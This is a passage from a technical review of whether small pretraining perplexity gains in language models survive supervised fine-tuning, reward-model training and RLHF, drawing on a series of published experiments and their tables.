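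plus small error terms. Here K is the number of steps taken by the copy, γ is the size of each step, and the cosine is higher when two batches push the parameters in similar directions. The first part is the usual loss and the second rewards agreement. Since γ is squared in the second part, a larger step puts more weight on agreement. Chen and colleagues used the largest step that did not raise the pretraining loss.

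They trained Llama-style models of five sizes with AdamW, with and without Nexus, and averaged the scores on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The sizes in the table exclude the parameters that convert tokens to vectors and back. Counting those, the 520-million model has about 1 billion parameters and the 2.3-billion model about 3 billion.

| Parameters | Loss, AdamW | Loss, Nexus | Score, AdamW | Score, Nexus | Gain |
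|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 2.038 | 2.031 | 15.4 | 16.2 | +0.8 |
| 300M | 1.909 | 1.901 | 20.7 | 22.2 | +1.5 |
| 520M | 1.826 | 1.826 | 21.9 | 23.6 | +1.7 |
| 1.2B | 1.714 | 1.707 | 29.1 | 31.7 | +2.6 |
| 2.3B | 1.606 | 1.602 | 37.1 | 40.3 | +3.2 |

The 520-million-parameter model gives the cleanest comparison because both methods have identical loss. Over three repeated runs of each method, their average losses were also the same, and Nexus scored 1.6 points higher, several times the spread between runs. At the other sizes, Nexus has 0.4% to 0.8% lower perplexity, which could account for part of its gain.

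Results for Muon, a newer optimizer that Chen and colleagues tested at 2.3 billion parameters, give an estimate of how much of Nexus's gain comes from lower perplexity. Muon lowered the loss by 0.029 and raised the average score by 2.3 points, or about 0.8 points for each 1% reduction in perplexity. At that rate, lower perplexity explains only 0.3 points of Nexus's 3.2-point gain at 2.3 billion parameters. If the same rate holds at 130 million parameters, it explains more than half of the 0.8-point gain there. The case for Nexus is therefore weakest at the smallest scale, where testing takes the least compute.

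The gains are also uneven across tests. At 2.3 billion parameters, accuracy on the maths test GSM8K rose from 44% to 59%, which accounts for more than half of the average gain. Accuracy on the GPQA science questions fell by 3.2 points. For both models that Chen and colleagues trained on a public dataset, nearly all of the average gain came from one coding test, MBPP.

#### Muon's gain follows its loss

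The comparison with Muon also supports relying on pretraining loss. Chen and colleagues plotted average loss on the benchmark texts against pretraining loss at many points in training. The curves for Muon and AdamW almost coincide, so models trained with either do about equally well on the benchmarks at the same pretraining loss, and Muon's advantage comes from reaching a lower pretraining loss. The curve for Nexus lies below both, so its models do better on the benchmarks at the same pretraining loss. A version of Nexus that normalized the gradients but took only one step with the copy, which removes the reward for agreement, followed the AdamW curve.

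Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the optimizer usually has little effect on the link between loss and benchmark results. These results agree with that finding, but they include an exception that can change which model a researcher would choose. The Muon model had 2.5% lower perplexity than the Nexus model but scored 39.4, while the Nexus model scored 40.3.

Nexus also outscored AdamW in some cases where its perplexity was worse. When maths made up 70% of the training data, Nexus had 0.7% higher perplexity but scored 2.4 points higher on average. With 40% maths, it had 0.3% higher perplexity and scored 3.8 points higher.

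Pretraining loss may not reflect these gains because Nexus appears to help most on subjects that are scarce in the training data, which contribute little to the average loss. When maths made up 10% of the data, Nexus helped most on maths tests. When maths made up 70%, its advantage on GSM8K disappeared, while its advantage on the general-knowledge test MMLU grew from 1.1 to 5.8 points.

Measuring perplexity on text resembling the intended tasks would have revealed much of the difference. In the main 2.3-billion comparison, Nexus lowered pretraining loss by only 0.004, but it lowered the average loss on the benchmark texts by 0.032, a perplexity advantage of about 3%. Changing the text would not have exposed the weakness of Liu and colleagues' look-up table, which made perfect predictions and fell short only when a classifier used its representations.

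The cause of Nexus's gains is less certain than the gains themselves. On GSM8K, the test with the largest improvement, the gradients of the training data and the test agreed slightly less under Nexus than under AdamW. Nexus also made the loss much flatter. Partway through training the 520-million-parameter model, the largest curvature of the loss was 1.6 with Nexus and 8.3 with AdamW, so the gains may come partly from flatness, the property Liu and colleagues studied. Nexus does not yet combine well with Muon, the optimizer that gives the lowest loss. Adding it to Muon slowed training and gave worse benchmark results than adding it to AdamW.

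## Whether fine-tuning keeps, shrinks or reverses a pretraining gain

SFT teaches a model new skills and an answer format, but it also changes the parameters that hold what the model learned in pretraining. Identical SFT can therefore preserve, shrink or reverse the gap between two base models. Researchers have reported all three outcomes, and differences between their experiments help explain why.

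### Benchmark leads that survive SFT

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) examined how well a base model's benchmark scores predict its scores after SFT. They pretrained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine data mixtures, combining each of three web-text sources with code and reference material in three proportions. The mixtures contained 65%, 45% or 25% web text and, respectively, 25%, 35% or 45% code.

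They then fine-tuned the models with SFT on Tulu-v2-mix, a general instruction dataset. For each of 20 multiple-choice benchmarks, they computed the Pearson correlation between accuracy before and after SFT across the nine mixtures. A value near 1 means the mixtures that scored higher before SFT also scored higher after it.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 240M parameters | 1B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
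| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PIQA | Practical goals | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| CommonsenseQA | General commonsense | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| WinoGrande | Filling a blank | −0.31 | 0.32 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | −0.34 | 0.53 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | −0.07 | −0.43 |
| Average of all 20 | | 0.49 | 0.59 |

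The HellaSwag ranking of the mixtures is almost unchanged after SFT at both sizes. At 240 million parameters, the correlation between the share of code and average commonsense accuracy was −0.86 before SFT and −0.78 after it. One reason the ranking holds is that the mixtures differ so much. Going from 25% to 45% code is a much larger change than most researchers test, and the effect of a smaller change might not persist as well.

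The correlations are imprecise because each rests on only nine mixtures. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and nine of the 20 benchmarks pass that mark at each model size. The evidence that larger models preserve rankings better is also weak. Between 240 million and 1 billion parameters, the correlation rose on 11 benchmarks and fell on eight. Fan and colleagues also list ten epochs of SFT for the larger models and five for the smaller ones, so size was not the only difference.

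Some tests were probably too hard to rank these models. After SFT, the 1-billion-parameter models averaged about 53% on the five tests of word and sentence meaning, where guessing gives 50%. When every model is close to guessing, their ranking before SFT is luck, and there is no reason for it to persist afterward. The average correlation on these tests was 0.32, compared with 0.73 on the seven commonsense tests, where the models scored about 11 points above chance. Four tests of whether one sentence follows from another don't fit this pattern. The models were barely above chance on them, yet the average correlation was 0.63, perhaps because a model biased toward one answer keeps that bias after SFT.

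Scores near chance can also mislead a team that tests a data mix on a small model and then scales up. Training on web text filtered for educational content, instead of the less filtered RefinedWeb collection, raised base accuracy on those four tests by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters but lowered it by 4.4 points at 1 billion. On the science tests, where the models did far better than guessing, the same filter raised accuracy by 2.1 and 2.5 points respectively.

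Fan and colleagues also tracked confidence, the average probability a model gives to the answer it chooses. At 240 million parameters, the average correlation between scores before and after SFT was higher for confidence (0.66) than for accuracy, but at 1 billion, confidence had the lower correlation (0.41). Confidence is also a poor basis for choosing a model for commonsense tasks, because within a given model, the tests with the highest confidence were not the ones with the highest accuracy.

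All these correlations are between accuracy scores. They support using some base benchmark scores, especially HellaSwag, as a guide to scores after SFT, but none of them involves perplexity.

*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) more closely compares two pretraining recipes for one 2-billion-parameter model. Both versions started from the same checkpoint, which had been trained on 439 billion tokens, and continued on the same pool of 960 billion. The uniform recipe shuffles the pool and gradually lowers the learning rate. The curriculum recipe puts the lower-rated text from each source first and the higher-rated text last, holds the learning rate constant near the end, and averages the parameters of six late checkpoints.

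The team ran three kinds of SFT on both base models, each three times with different data orders. The token counts in the table include only response tokens.

| SFT data | Tokens | Test | Uniform | Curriculum | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly school maths | 41 million | GSM8K | 66.9 | 68.7 | +1.8 |
| Maths, code and some pretraining text | 531 million | GSM8K | 74.1 | 76.1 | +2.0 |
| Mixed instructions | 82 million | Average of 15 benchmarks | 54.0 | 55.1 | +1.2 |

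The curriculum model led in all six maths runs, by 1.2 to 3.3 points. Luo and colleagues suspected that its lead might be a temporary effect of seeing the best data last, but SFT on 13 times as many tokens did not shrink it.

The curriculum model's lead on the 15 benchmarks also seems to have stayed about the same after SFT. Luo and colleagues fitted a curve relating training cost to average score for the uniform recipe, and it implies that the curriculum model led by roughly 1.4 points before SFT, compared with 1.2 points after.

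However, the curriculum model's lead shifted to different tests. After mixed SFT, the curriculum model scored 50.9% on HellaSwag and the uniform model scored 43.7%, a gap that accounted for 41% of the average gain. Before SFT, the curriculum model had scored 63.2% and a uniform model with half as many second-phase tokens had scored 63.6%, so the two recipes were probably about level on HellaSwag as base models. Most of the 7-point gap seems to have opened during SFT, because the uniform model lost more of its ability.

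On GSM8K, by contrast, the curriculum model led after maths-heavy SFT but trailed by 0.7 points after mixed SFT, though the two evaluations also used different prompts. Luo and colleagues chose and compared their base models by benchmark scores, so this experiment also concerns benchmark leads, not perplexity.

### Perplexity gaps that vanish on insensitive tests

*Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (Großer, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) did start from perplexity, with much smaller models of 16 million parameters. Federated pretraining trains one model on data from many owners, such as hospitals, without collecting the data in one place. The team trained 26 models this way with different settings, using 105 million tokens split among 800 simulated owners, and one more conventionally on the pooled data.

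Perplexity on held-out text was 89 for the conventional model and between 216 and 384 for the federated ones. The gap between the best and worst models is 1.46 nats, about 150 times the size of a 1% perplexity gain. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that includes MNLI.

After fine-tuning, the federated models scored between 50.0 and 53.1. The conventional model scored 51.9, slightly below the model with the worst perplexity, which scored 52.5. The rank correlation between perplexity and score was −0.25, which is weak but in the expected direction, since lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

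Großer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can overwrite or compensate for differences from pretraining, but their control experiment suggests a simpler explanation. Five models fine-tuned without any pretraining scored 52.0 on average, compared with 52.2 for the federated models, so pretraining added only about a quarter of a point on this test. With so little difference between pretrained and untrained models, the test can't be used to distinguish good pretraining from bad, whatever fine-tuning does to the parameters.

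The team tried two ways of making the test depend more on pretraining. In one, they froze each pretrained model and trained only a new output layer. The models with higher perplexity then did slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. But many scores were close to what guessing would get. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, most models got about 37%.

In the other, they fine-tuned only five of the models, using 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the data. Scores spread out more, but the models still did not rank in the same order as they did by perplexity. Much of the spread at 1% came from a single paraphrase test, on which scores ranged from 11 to 76.

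The models with lower perplexity in pretraining also predicted the text of the GLUE tests better without any fine-tuning, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. But these models gave no better answers after fine-tuning. Großer and colleagues treat the perplexity ranking as the correct one and warn against relying on fine-tuned scores. A researcher who wants a good fine-tuned model would instead conclude that a very large perplexity gain brought almost no benefit on GLUE at this size.

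A weak correlation after fine-tuning can mean that scores on the test don't depend on what the models learned in pretraining. Checking this by fine-tuning an untrained model alongside the pretrained ones takes little extra compute. If the untrained model scores as well as they do, the test can't be used to compare their pretraining.

### Longer pretraining that makes the fine-tuned model worse

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case in which the better base model performed worse as an assistant after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for training assistants to be helpful and harmless. They tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint and averaged three runs.

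Base scores kept rising throughout pretraining. After SFT, however, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to instructions, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. It also scored lower on HellaSwag and PIQA. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

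Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more easily damaged by changes to its parameters. To test this, they pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the finished parameters. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with more pretraining. Early in pretraining, the models improved faster than this damage grew, so perplexity after adding noise fell. Later, improvement slowed while the damage kept growing, and perplexity rose again. This rise began earlier when they added more noise.

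A simplified network shows why this can happen. It learns a set of patterns one at a time, strongest first. If the n-th pattern has strength σₙ, the network has d dimensions and the noise has size γ, then learning that pattern changes the noisy network's loss by at least

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2$$

The first part is the extra damage from noise, which now distorts one more pattern that the network has learned. The second part is the benefit of learning the pattern. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. A pattern of strength 2 then lowers the loss by 3.0 and one of strength 1 lowers it by 0.5, but a pattern of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. The benefit shrinks with the square of the strength, so beyond some point each new pattern raises the loss.

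SFT changes parameters systematically, so the team repeated the test with real fine-tuning of 30-million-parameter models. At a fixed learning rate, they found the same growing damage to perplexity on general web text. A lower learning rate limits the damage, but also how much the model learns from SFT. The outcome then depends on how quickly the best learning rate falls as pretraining gets longer. Longer pretraining still helps if that rate falls quickly, but if it hardly falls, the model gets worse at both the new task and predicting general text.

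With the best learning rate chosen for each of six tasks, long pretraining eventually worsened general perplexity in four cases and performance on the new task itself in two.

Springer and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the OLMo-1B evidence. All the checkpoints come from one run with a falling learning rate, so later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in learning rate as well as training length. The small-model experiments avoid this problem by lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. But they measure perplexity, so they support the explanation without reproducing the drop in benchmark scores.

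The effect also did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but in the 1-billion model it began at about 2.5 trillion tokens. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned on images, longer pretraining kept improving the image scores, while the results on PIQA got worse.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* compares two fine-tuned copies of each OLMo-2-1B checkpoint, one trained on Anthropic-HH and the other on AlpacaFarm. When a language model judged the copies' answers against each other, the Anthropic-HH copy's win rate fell from 14% to 9% as pretraining got longer. In a separate measurement, longer pretraining improved that copy's loss on Anthropic-HH conversations but not on AlpacaFarm ones.

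The win rate is relative, so it does not show that the Anthropic-HH copy got worse. The AlpacaFarm copy may have improved more. The win rate is therefore weaker evidence of a reversal than Springer and colleagues' scores.

The win rate fell as the model's effective rank rose. This is a measure of how many independent directions its internal representations use:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

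Here pᵢ is the share of the total variation that lies along direction i. Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. The researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational, and a later test in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* makes effective rank look unpromising for choosing checkpoints. *Generalization Dynamics* correlated effective rank and similar measures with how well checkpoints generalized, using the model's best layer for each measure. The average correlations were 0.35 to 0.56, but choosing the best layer gave even a random measure a correlation of about 0.4.

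### Gains that come and go between checkpoints

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* also found abrupt changes during pretraining that are not visible in the loss. The researchers studied checkpoints of Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using simple prompts in which a superficial pattern suggests one answer and the task requires another. For example, a prompt lists three addition or subtraction problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, then asks for 68 − 60. A model that follows the pattern answers 4 instead of 8.

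On this test, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ten common datasets stayed stable during pretraining, so the model had not become unstable in general. A single further training step hardly changed the answers, so the swings were not caused by one unlucky step. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

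The researchers suggest that shortcuts and general solutions compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which prevails. To test this, they continued pretraining one 32-billion-parameter checkpoint on different selections of data. The model's behavior swung widely with random data, while data chosen to favor the pattern or the sum made the model favor it more consistently.

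These swings also affect fine-tuning. In one test, the researchers trained checkpoints on examples of insecure code and measured whether the models then chose harmful answers to unrelated questions. The same training made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely.

The researchers picked the 4.5- and 4.9-trillion-token checkpoints, which were not adjacent, because one did consistently well on the simple prompts and the other consistently badly. The gap between their GPQA scores after the same maths SFT is therefore probably larger than it would be for two checkpoints chosen at random.

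However, the advantage extended to a different kind of SFT. After general instruction tuning with a small amount of safety data, the 4.5-trillion checkpoint scored 53% on robustness to attacks that begin the model's reply with the first words of a harmful answer, while the other checkpoint scored 21%. Further pretraining improved results on maths, the subject of the SFT, but not on GPQA, so the best checkpoint can depend on the later use.

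These results have limited relevance to small models. The 7-billion-parameter model often relied on the superficial pattern throughout pretraining and scored near 0% on some tests. A model under 1 billion parameters might fail these tests at every checkpoint, in which case its results would be steady but uninformative.

### What decides the outcome

The length of pretraining relative to model size helps explain why more pretraining helped in some experiments and hurt in others. The table compares four runs, two of them described in earlier sections, in which researchers fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining.

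| Run | Longest pretraining | Tokens per parameter | Effect of longer pretraining after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths model of Shen and colleagues, 1B | 200 billion tokens | 200 | Higher scores |
| 801-30B-A3B, 30B | 11.8 trillion | 390 | Higher scores |
| OLMo-2 in Springer and colleagues, 7B | 3 trillion | 430 | No reversal |
| OLMo-1B in Springer and colleagues | 3 trillion | 3,000 | Lower scores beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens |

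The pattern fits the sensitivity account, though the 801 model is a complication. It still improved with 3,900 tokens per parameter, counting only the roughly 3 billion parameters it uses for each token. The table also mixes different kinds of later training, so it can suggest that a threshold exists but not where it is.

Most small-scale experiments stay far below 2,500 tokens per parameter. The Olmo 3 data tests used 100, and Zhao and colleagues' comparison of architectures used about 20. Overtraining is therefore unlikely to be why a new component fails after SFT in such a test. But these tests also can't detect overtraining problems that appear if the team later trains a small final model on trillions of tokens.

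Sensitivity to parameter changes might matter even without long pretraining. A new optimizer or learning rate could lower the loss but leave the model easier to damage, and SFT would then undo the gain. This could explain why, when Zeng and colleagues' variants differed only in learning rate, the one with lower perplexity usually did worse on commonsense after SFT. No one has tested this on those variants. A simple first step would be to add the same noise to each variant's parameters and compare how much perplexity rises.

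The size and source of the gap also matter. In Zhang and colleagues' train-before-test experiment, perplexity rankings among models of very different sizes stayed largely the same after fine-tuning. The HellaSwag ranking also stayed the same in Fan and colleagues' study, where the data mixtures were very different. But Großer and colleagues' result shows that even a very large gap makes no difference on a test that doesn't depend on pretraining.

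The SFT data then determines which differences show. Luo and colleagues' two models swapped ranks on GSM8K when the SFT data changed from mostly maths to mixed instructions. A short SFT run, such as the 801 team's tiny SFT, is therefore most informative when its data resembles the data planned for the final model. Models that tie after SFT may still differ later. Lu and colleagues' six nearly identical models stayed close through SFT and separated only in preference training and reinforcement learning.

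## Whether perplexity gains reach reward models and RLHF

The most direct test would apply identical RLHF to base models of the same size whose pretraining perplexity differs by a percent or two, then compare the rewards they reach. A search found no such study, and the existing evidence is indirect. Some researchers have measured how reward-model accuracy changes with model size or with the starting model. Others have run reinforcement learning on small models that differ in size or pretraining data. Few of these studies report pretraining perplexity.

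### Model size and reward-model accuracy

Larger models have lower pretraining loss, so if lower loss makes a better reward model, larger models should make better ones. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how much better. They built reward models from seven language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. After ordinary pretraining, each model learned from comparisons assembled from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and then from choices that paid workers made while chatting with an assistant. On the helpfulness part of that data, preference accuracy roughly followed

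$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons.

The formula does not specify the base of the logarithm. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten adds 0.7 points of accuracy if the base is 10, or 1.6 points if the logarithm is natural, as in the paper's other formulas. With either base, about three times as many comparisons adds as much accuracy as ten times the parameters, because this equivalence depends only on the ratio of the two coefficients.

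In the Nexus experiments, increasing the AdamW models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters lowered their loss by 0.32 nats. The formula with natural logarithms gives about 1.6 points of reward-model accuracy for the same increase in size. If accuracy depended only on loss, a 1% perplexity gain would therefore raise accuracy by roughly 0.05 points. A test with 10,000 preference pairs has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so it could not detect this gain. The two sets of models were trained on different text, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. The estimate also assumes that a new component lowers loss in the same way as a larger model does.

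Bai and colleagues warn that the trend does not hold for all preference data. When they trained on comparisons of summaries, behavior changed abruptly between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and no simple formula fit the results. They suggest this may be because a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries. On data like this, comparing two base models at 200 million parameters may do little to predict how versions with several billion would compare.

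Other results show gaps far larger than the formula predicts. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, trained reward models on the Anthropic-HH conversations. Pythia with 410 million parameters reached 58.9% accuracy, the 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model 71.7% and the 13-billion version 72.0%. The formula predicts a gap of about 2 points between the two smaller models, but the gap was 12.8. Size is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the Llama models had already been trained for chat and Pythia had not.

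The newest results on small reward models concern the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained reward models on Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter reward model took the place of human judges and labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed model writes N responses and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. They varied N up to 8,192 and recorded the largest improvement according to the 70-billion-parameter judge. With M comparisons, that peak followed

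$$\text{peak gain} = a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$$

The curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation at all three sizes. By this formula, increasing the comparisons from 600 to about 10,000 gives half the improvement of increasing them to 300,000. When noise made a third of the labels differ from the judge's true ranking, the same shape still fitted, though a plain logarithm fitted slightly better for the smallest model.

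Aouad and colleagues fitted a and b separately for each model size, and their formula has no term for size or pretraining loss. A team can use their results to decide how much preference data to collect, but not to estimate how much a better base model would add.

### The starting model matters more than its size

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 chat models with 494 million to 10.3 billion parameters. Each was trained on the same preference data and tested on RewardBench, which has about 3,000 preference pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Most developers start from a Llama 3 model, but replacing it with the best model of similar size raised the score by 3% to 14%, far more than the 2022 formula gives for an increase in parameters.

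The researchers then tested whether 33 common benchmarks, parameter counts and training tokens could have identified the best starting model in advance. Many benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 or more with the reward-model score, and the strongest was ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another. But the top models on a benchmark often did not make the best reward models. As with perplexity among models of one size, a high correlation across a wide range of models did not help much with choosing among the leaders. A formula combining four benchmarks with the parameter count did better, increasing the overlap between predicted and actual top-five to top-ten lists by 18% on average.

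Fine-tuning before reward training had a larger effect than most choices of base model. A reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 scored 72.9 on RewardBench, while one built on the same model after SFT scored 84.2, with most of the gain in safety and difficult chat comparisons. Starting from versions that had also been through preference optimization or reinforcement learning lowered the score by 3% to 5%. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a harder successor to that test, reports a similar pattern. Every post-trained version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama made a better reward model than the base version, although Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored higher there than the SFT-only one.

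These results are evidence against using perplexity to predict reward-model accuracy. Instruction tuning usually worsens a model's perplexity on general text, yet here it raised reward-model accuracy by 11 points. A lower pretraining loss can help a reward model only if its benefit lasts through SFT, and SFT probably improves accuracy far more than a small difference in loss would.

### RLHF on models of 70 to 410 million parameters

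*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* reports the closest experiment on a policy's final reward at the scale where most architecture tests take place. It covers 15 runs, with three Pythia models and two SmolLM2 models each trained separately on children's stories, news articles and Wikipedia text. Each run used SFT on 10,000 examples, a reward model built from the fine-tuned model, and 250 steps of PPO.

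The table gives perplexity after SFT and the win rate, which is the estimated chance that the run's reward model scores a response written after PPO higher than one written before it. A win rate of 50% means PPO made no difference on this measure.

| Model | Stories: perplexity | Stories: win rate | News: perplexity | News: win rate | Wikipedia: perplexity | Wikipedia: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
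| Pythia 70M | 51.4 | 48.6% | 70.3 | 45.7% | 115.1 | 48.6% |
| Pythia 160M | 13.5 | 52.8% | 29.4 | 45.6% | 53.5 | 50.5% |
| Pythia 410M | 6.5 | 59.9% | 16.2 | 45.9% | 25.4 | 39.9% |
| SmolLM2 135M | 7.0 | 53.0% | 18.8 | 47.1% | 24.4 | 50.3% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 5.3 | 59.7% | 12.7 | 50.0% | 16.7 | 56.5% |

The researchers conclude that PPO helps only when perplexity after SFT is below about 20 and the reward model can tell good responses from bad ones. All the clear gains fall below that perplexity threshold, but three of the eight runs below it gained nothing. All three were on news articles, where PPO helped none of the five models, so the type of text predicts the result about as well as perplexity does. Only four of the 15 changes were large enough to stand out from the variation between prompts. Three were gains, and the fourth was a loss for the 410-million-parameter Pythia on Wikipedia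 text. The researchers ran each combination of model and text type only once, so they could not measure the variation between training runs.

Pythia and SmolLM2 use different tokenizers, so perplexity can't be compared between the two families, and a perplexity of 20 is not the same standard for both. Models within a family can still be compared. Across the three kinds of text, there are 12 pairs of models from the same family, and the model with lower perplexity has the higher win rate in nine of them. These pairs are weak evidence about small perplexity gains, because the models in each pair differ in size by a factor of at least two.

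The synthetic preference data limits what the rewards mean. To make a bad response, the researchers cut the real continuation off halfway, shuffled its sentences or substituted text from another example. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to give higher scores to complete, ordered and relevant text, but learns nothing about whether an answer is correct or useful. A higher reward is therefore not evidence that people would like the responses better.

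Reward levels are also hard to compare between models. According to the paper, the scores in its main results come from each run's own reward model, and those in a later comparison come from one shared reward model. Yet each of the two SmolLM2 models has the same score in both places. The win rates avoid this problem because each compares responses from one run under one reward model.

The paper measures perplexity after SFT, so the result reflects both pretraining and how well the model adapted to the new text. The paper is also inconsistent about which text it used, describing it as reference text in one place and the model's own continuations in another. Using the continuations would favor repetitive models, since repeated text is easy to predict.

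The researchers also found two software problems that could make a good small model look unable to improve. To save memory, they trained small sets of added parameters (LoRA adapters) instead of the whole model. A widely used library sometimes froze these adapters during PPO without warning, so the reward did not change. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, low-precision arithmetic could produce enormous errors in the first few steps. A team that sees no reward gain at this scale should rule out both problems before blaming the base model.

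Bai and colleagues ran RLHF on models across their full range of sizes and tested them on seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag and LAMBADA. When prompts contained no example questions, RLHF raised the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models but lowered those of the small ones. The researchers warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. A model with under a billion parameters can therefore gain reward while losing the commonsense skills that its lower perplexity was expected to bring.

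Held-out loss can still help at this stage if researchers measure it on examples of the task. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), longer SFT kept improving scores before reinforcement learning but reduced what reinforcement learning could add, as Aphale and Liu also found. Loss on held-out SFT examples rose with longer SFT, and the researchers use it to discard candidates that have both a lower score and a higher loss than another candidate. This loss is the same quantity as pretraining loss, but measuring it after SFT can reveal overfitting that a base model's perplexity cannot.

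### Six models that match after SFT

Lu and colleagues come closest to varying only a small part of pretraining. Their six models, which scored almost the same after SFT, started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that had seen 49 billion tokens. The final 500 million tokens came from web text, more heavily filtered web text, writing about values and model behavior, safety text, mathematical text and synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them.

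The copies' refusal rates diverged during preference optimization on 60,000 pairs, which taught the models to be helpful but also made them refuse less. Averaged over three tests, the refusal rate fell 32.2 points for the copy that ended on web text and 24.0 points for the copy that ended on safety text. It fell about as much for most of the other copies as for the web copy. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, also lowered refusal more in the web copy (16.9 points) than in the safety copy (6.1 points).

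However, the two copies earned almost the same reward. After reinforcement learning, they solved 59.4% and 58.7% of the arithmetic problems, and their learning curves overlapped. After preference optimization, each gave the preferred response a higher probability in only about half of held-out pairs. The hidden difference from pretraining therefore appeared in a behavior that neither kind of training rewarded. The experiment does not show that such differences change how much reward a model can gain.

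The timing of the safety text mattered as much as its content. In a separate test, two copies were trained on the same filtered web text and safety text in opposite orders, and the one trained on safety text last kept much more of its refusal behavior. The effect also shrank with longer base-model training. The safety copy's advantage under preference optimization was 9.1 points when the final 500 million tokens came after 49 billion, 3.0 points after 504 billion and 0.5 points after 4 trillion. Experiments on sub-billion-parameter models usually involve short pretraining, so they are more exposed to this kind of effect than full-scale models.

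The safety copy, which kept more of its refusal behavior, also refused more harmless requests than the web copy and scored 0.9 points lower on average across four capability tests.

### Pretraining data and the gain from reinforcement learning

Changes to the pretraining data can have larger effects on the reward itself. For *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematical. They then ran reinforcement learning directly on saved checkpoints, rewarding correct final answers. Even the checkpoint pretrained on only 4 billion tokens improved on GSM8K, from about 2% to about 18%. Some runs from checkpoints with 4 to 10 billion tokens did not improve at all, and the reported figures exclude them.

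Reinforcement learning added less on the harder MATH benchmark, so the researchers tried two ways to increase the gain. They pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 50 billion tokens, and they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model with another 10 billion tokens rich in maths and reasoning mixed in. The larger model scored higher than the original both before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain was no larger. The 1-billion-parameter model with the extra data gained much more.

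Perplexity on general text would almost certainly favor the 4-billion-parameter model, since a fourfold increase in size lowers general loss far more than a 20% increase in data. That choice would be right for a team that only wants to beat the original model's final score, but perplexity would be a poor guide to how much post-training can improve each model. The chess models of Shen and colleagues, which were also rewarded for checkable answers, showed a related pattern in which more pretraining tokens sped up later improvement more than a larger model did.

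Bansal and colleagues also found that base models more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts were also more likely to do so after reinforcement learning, on both GSM8K and MATH. This fits the argument that reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from. However, this predictor is measured on the task itself, so a team would need to use separate questions to avoid choosing a model by its test score.

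In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) show why average loss may not indicate what reinforcement learning will strengthen. They pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text mixed with three sets of worked problems. Two sets, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, give solutions as code in different styles, and the third, OpenMathInstruct2, gives them in ordinary language. They could therefore tell from a model's answer which set it was imitating.

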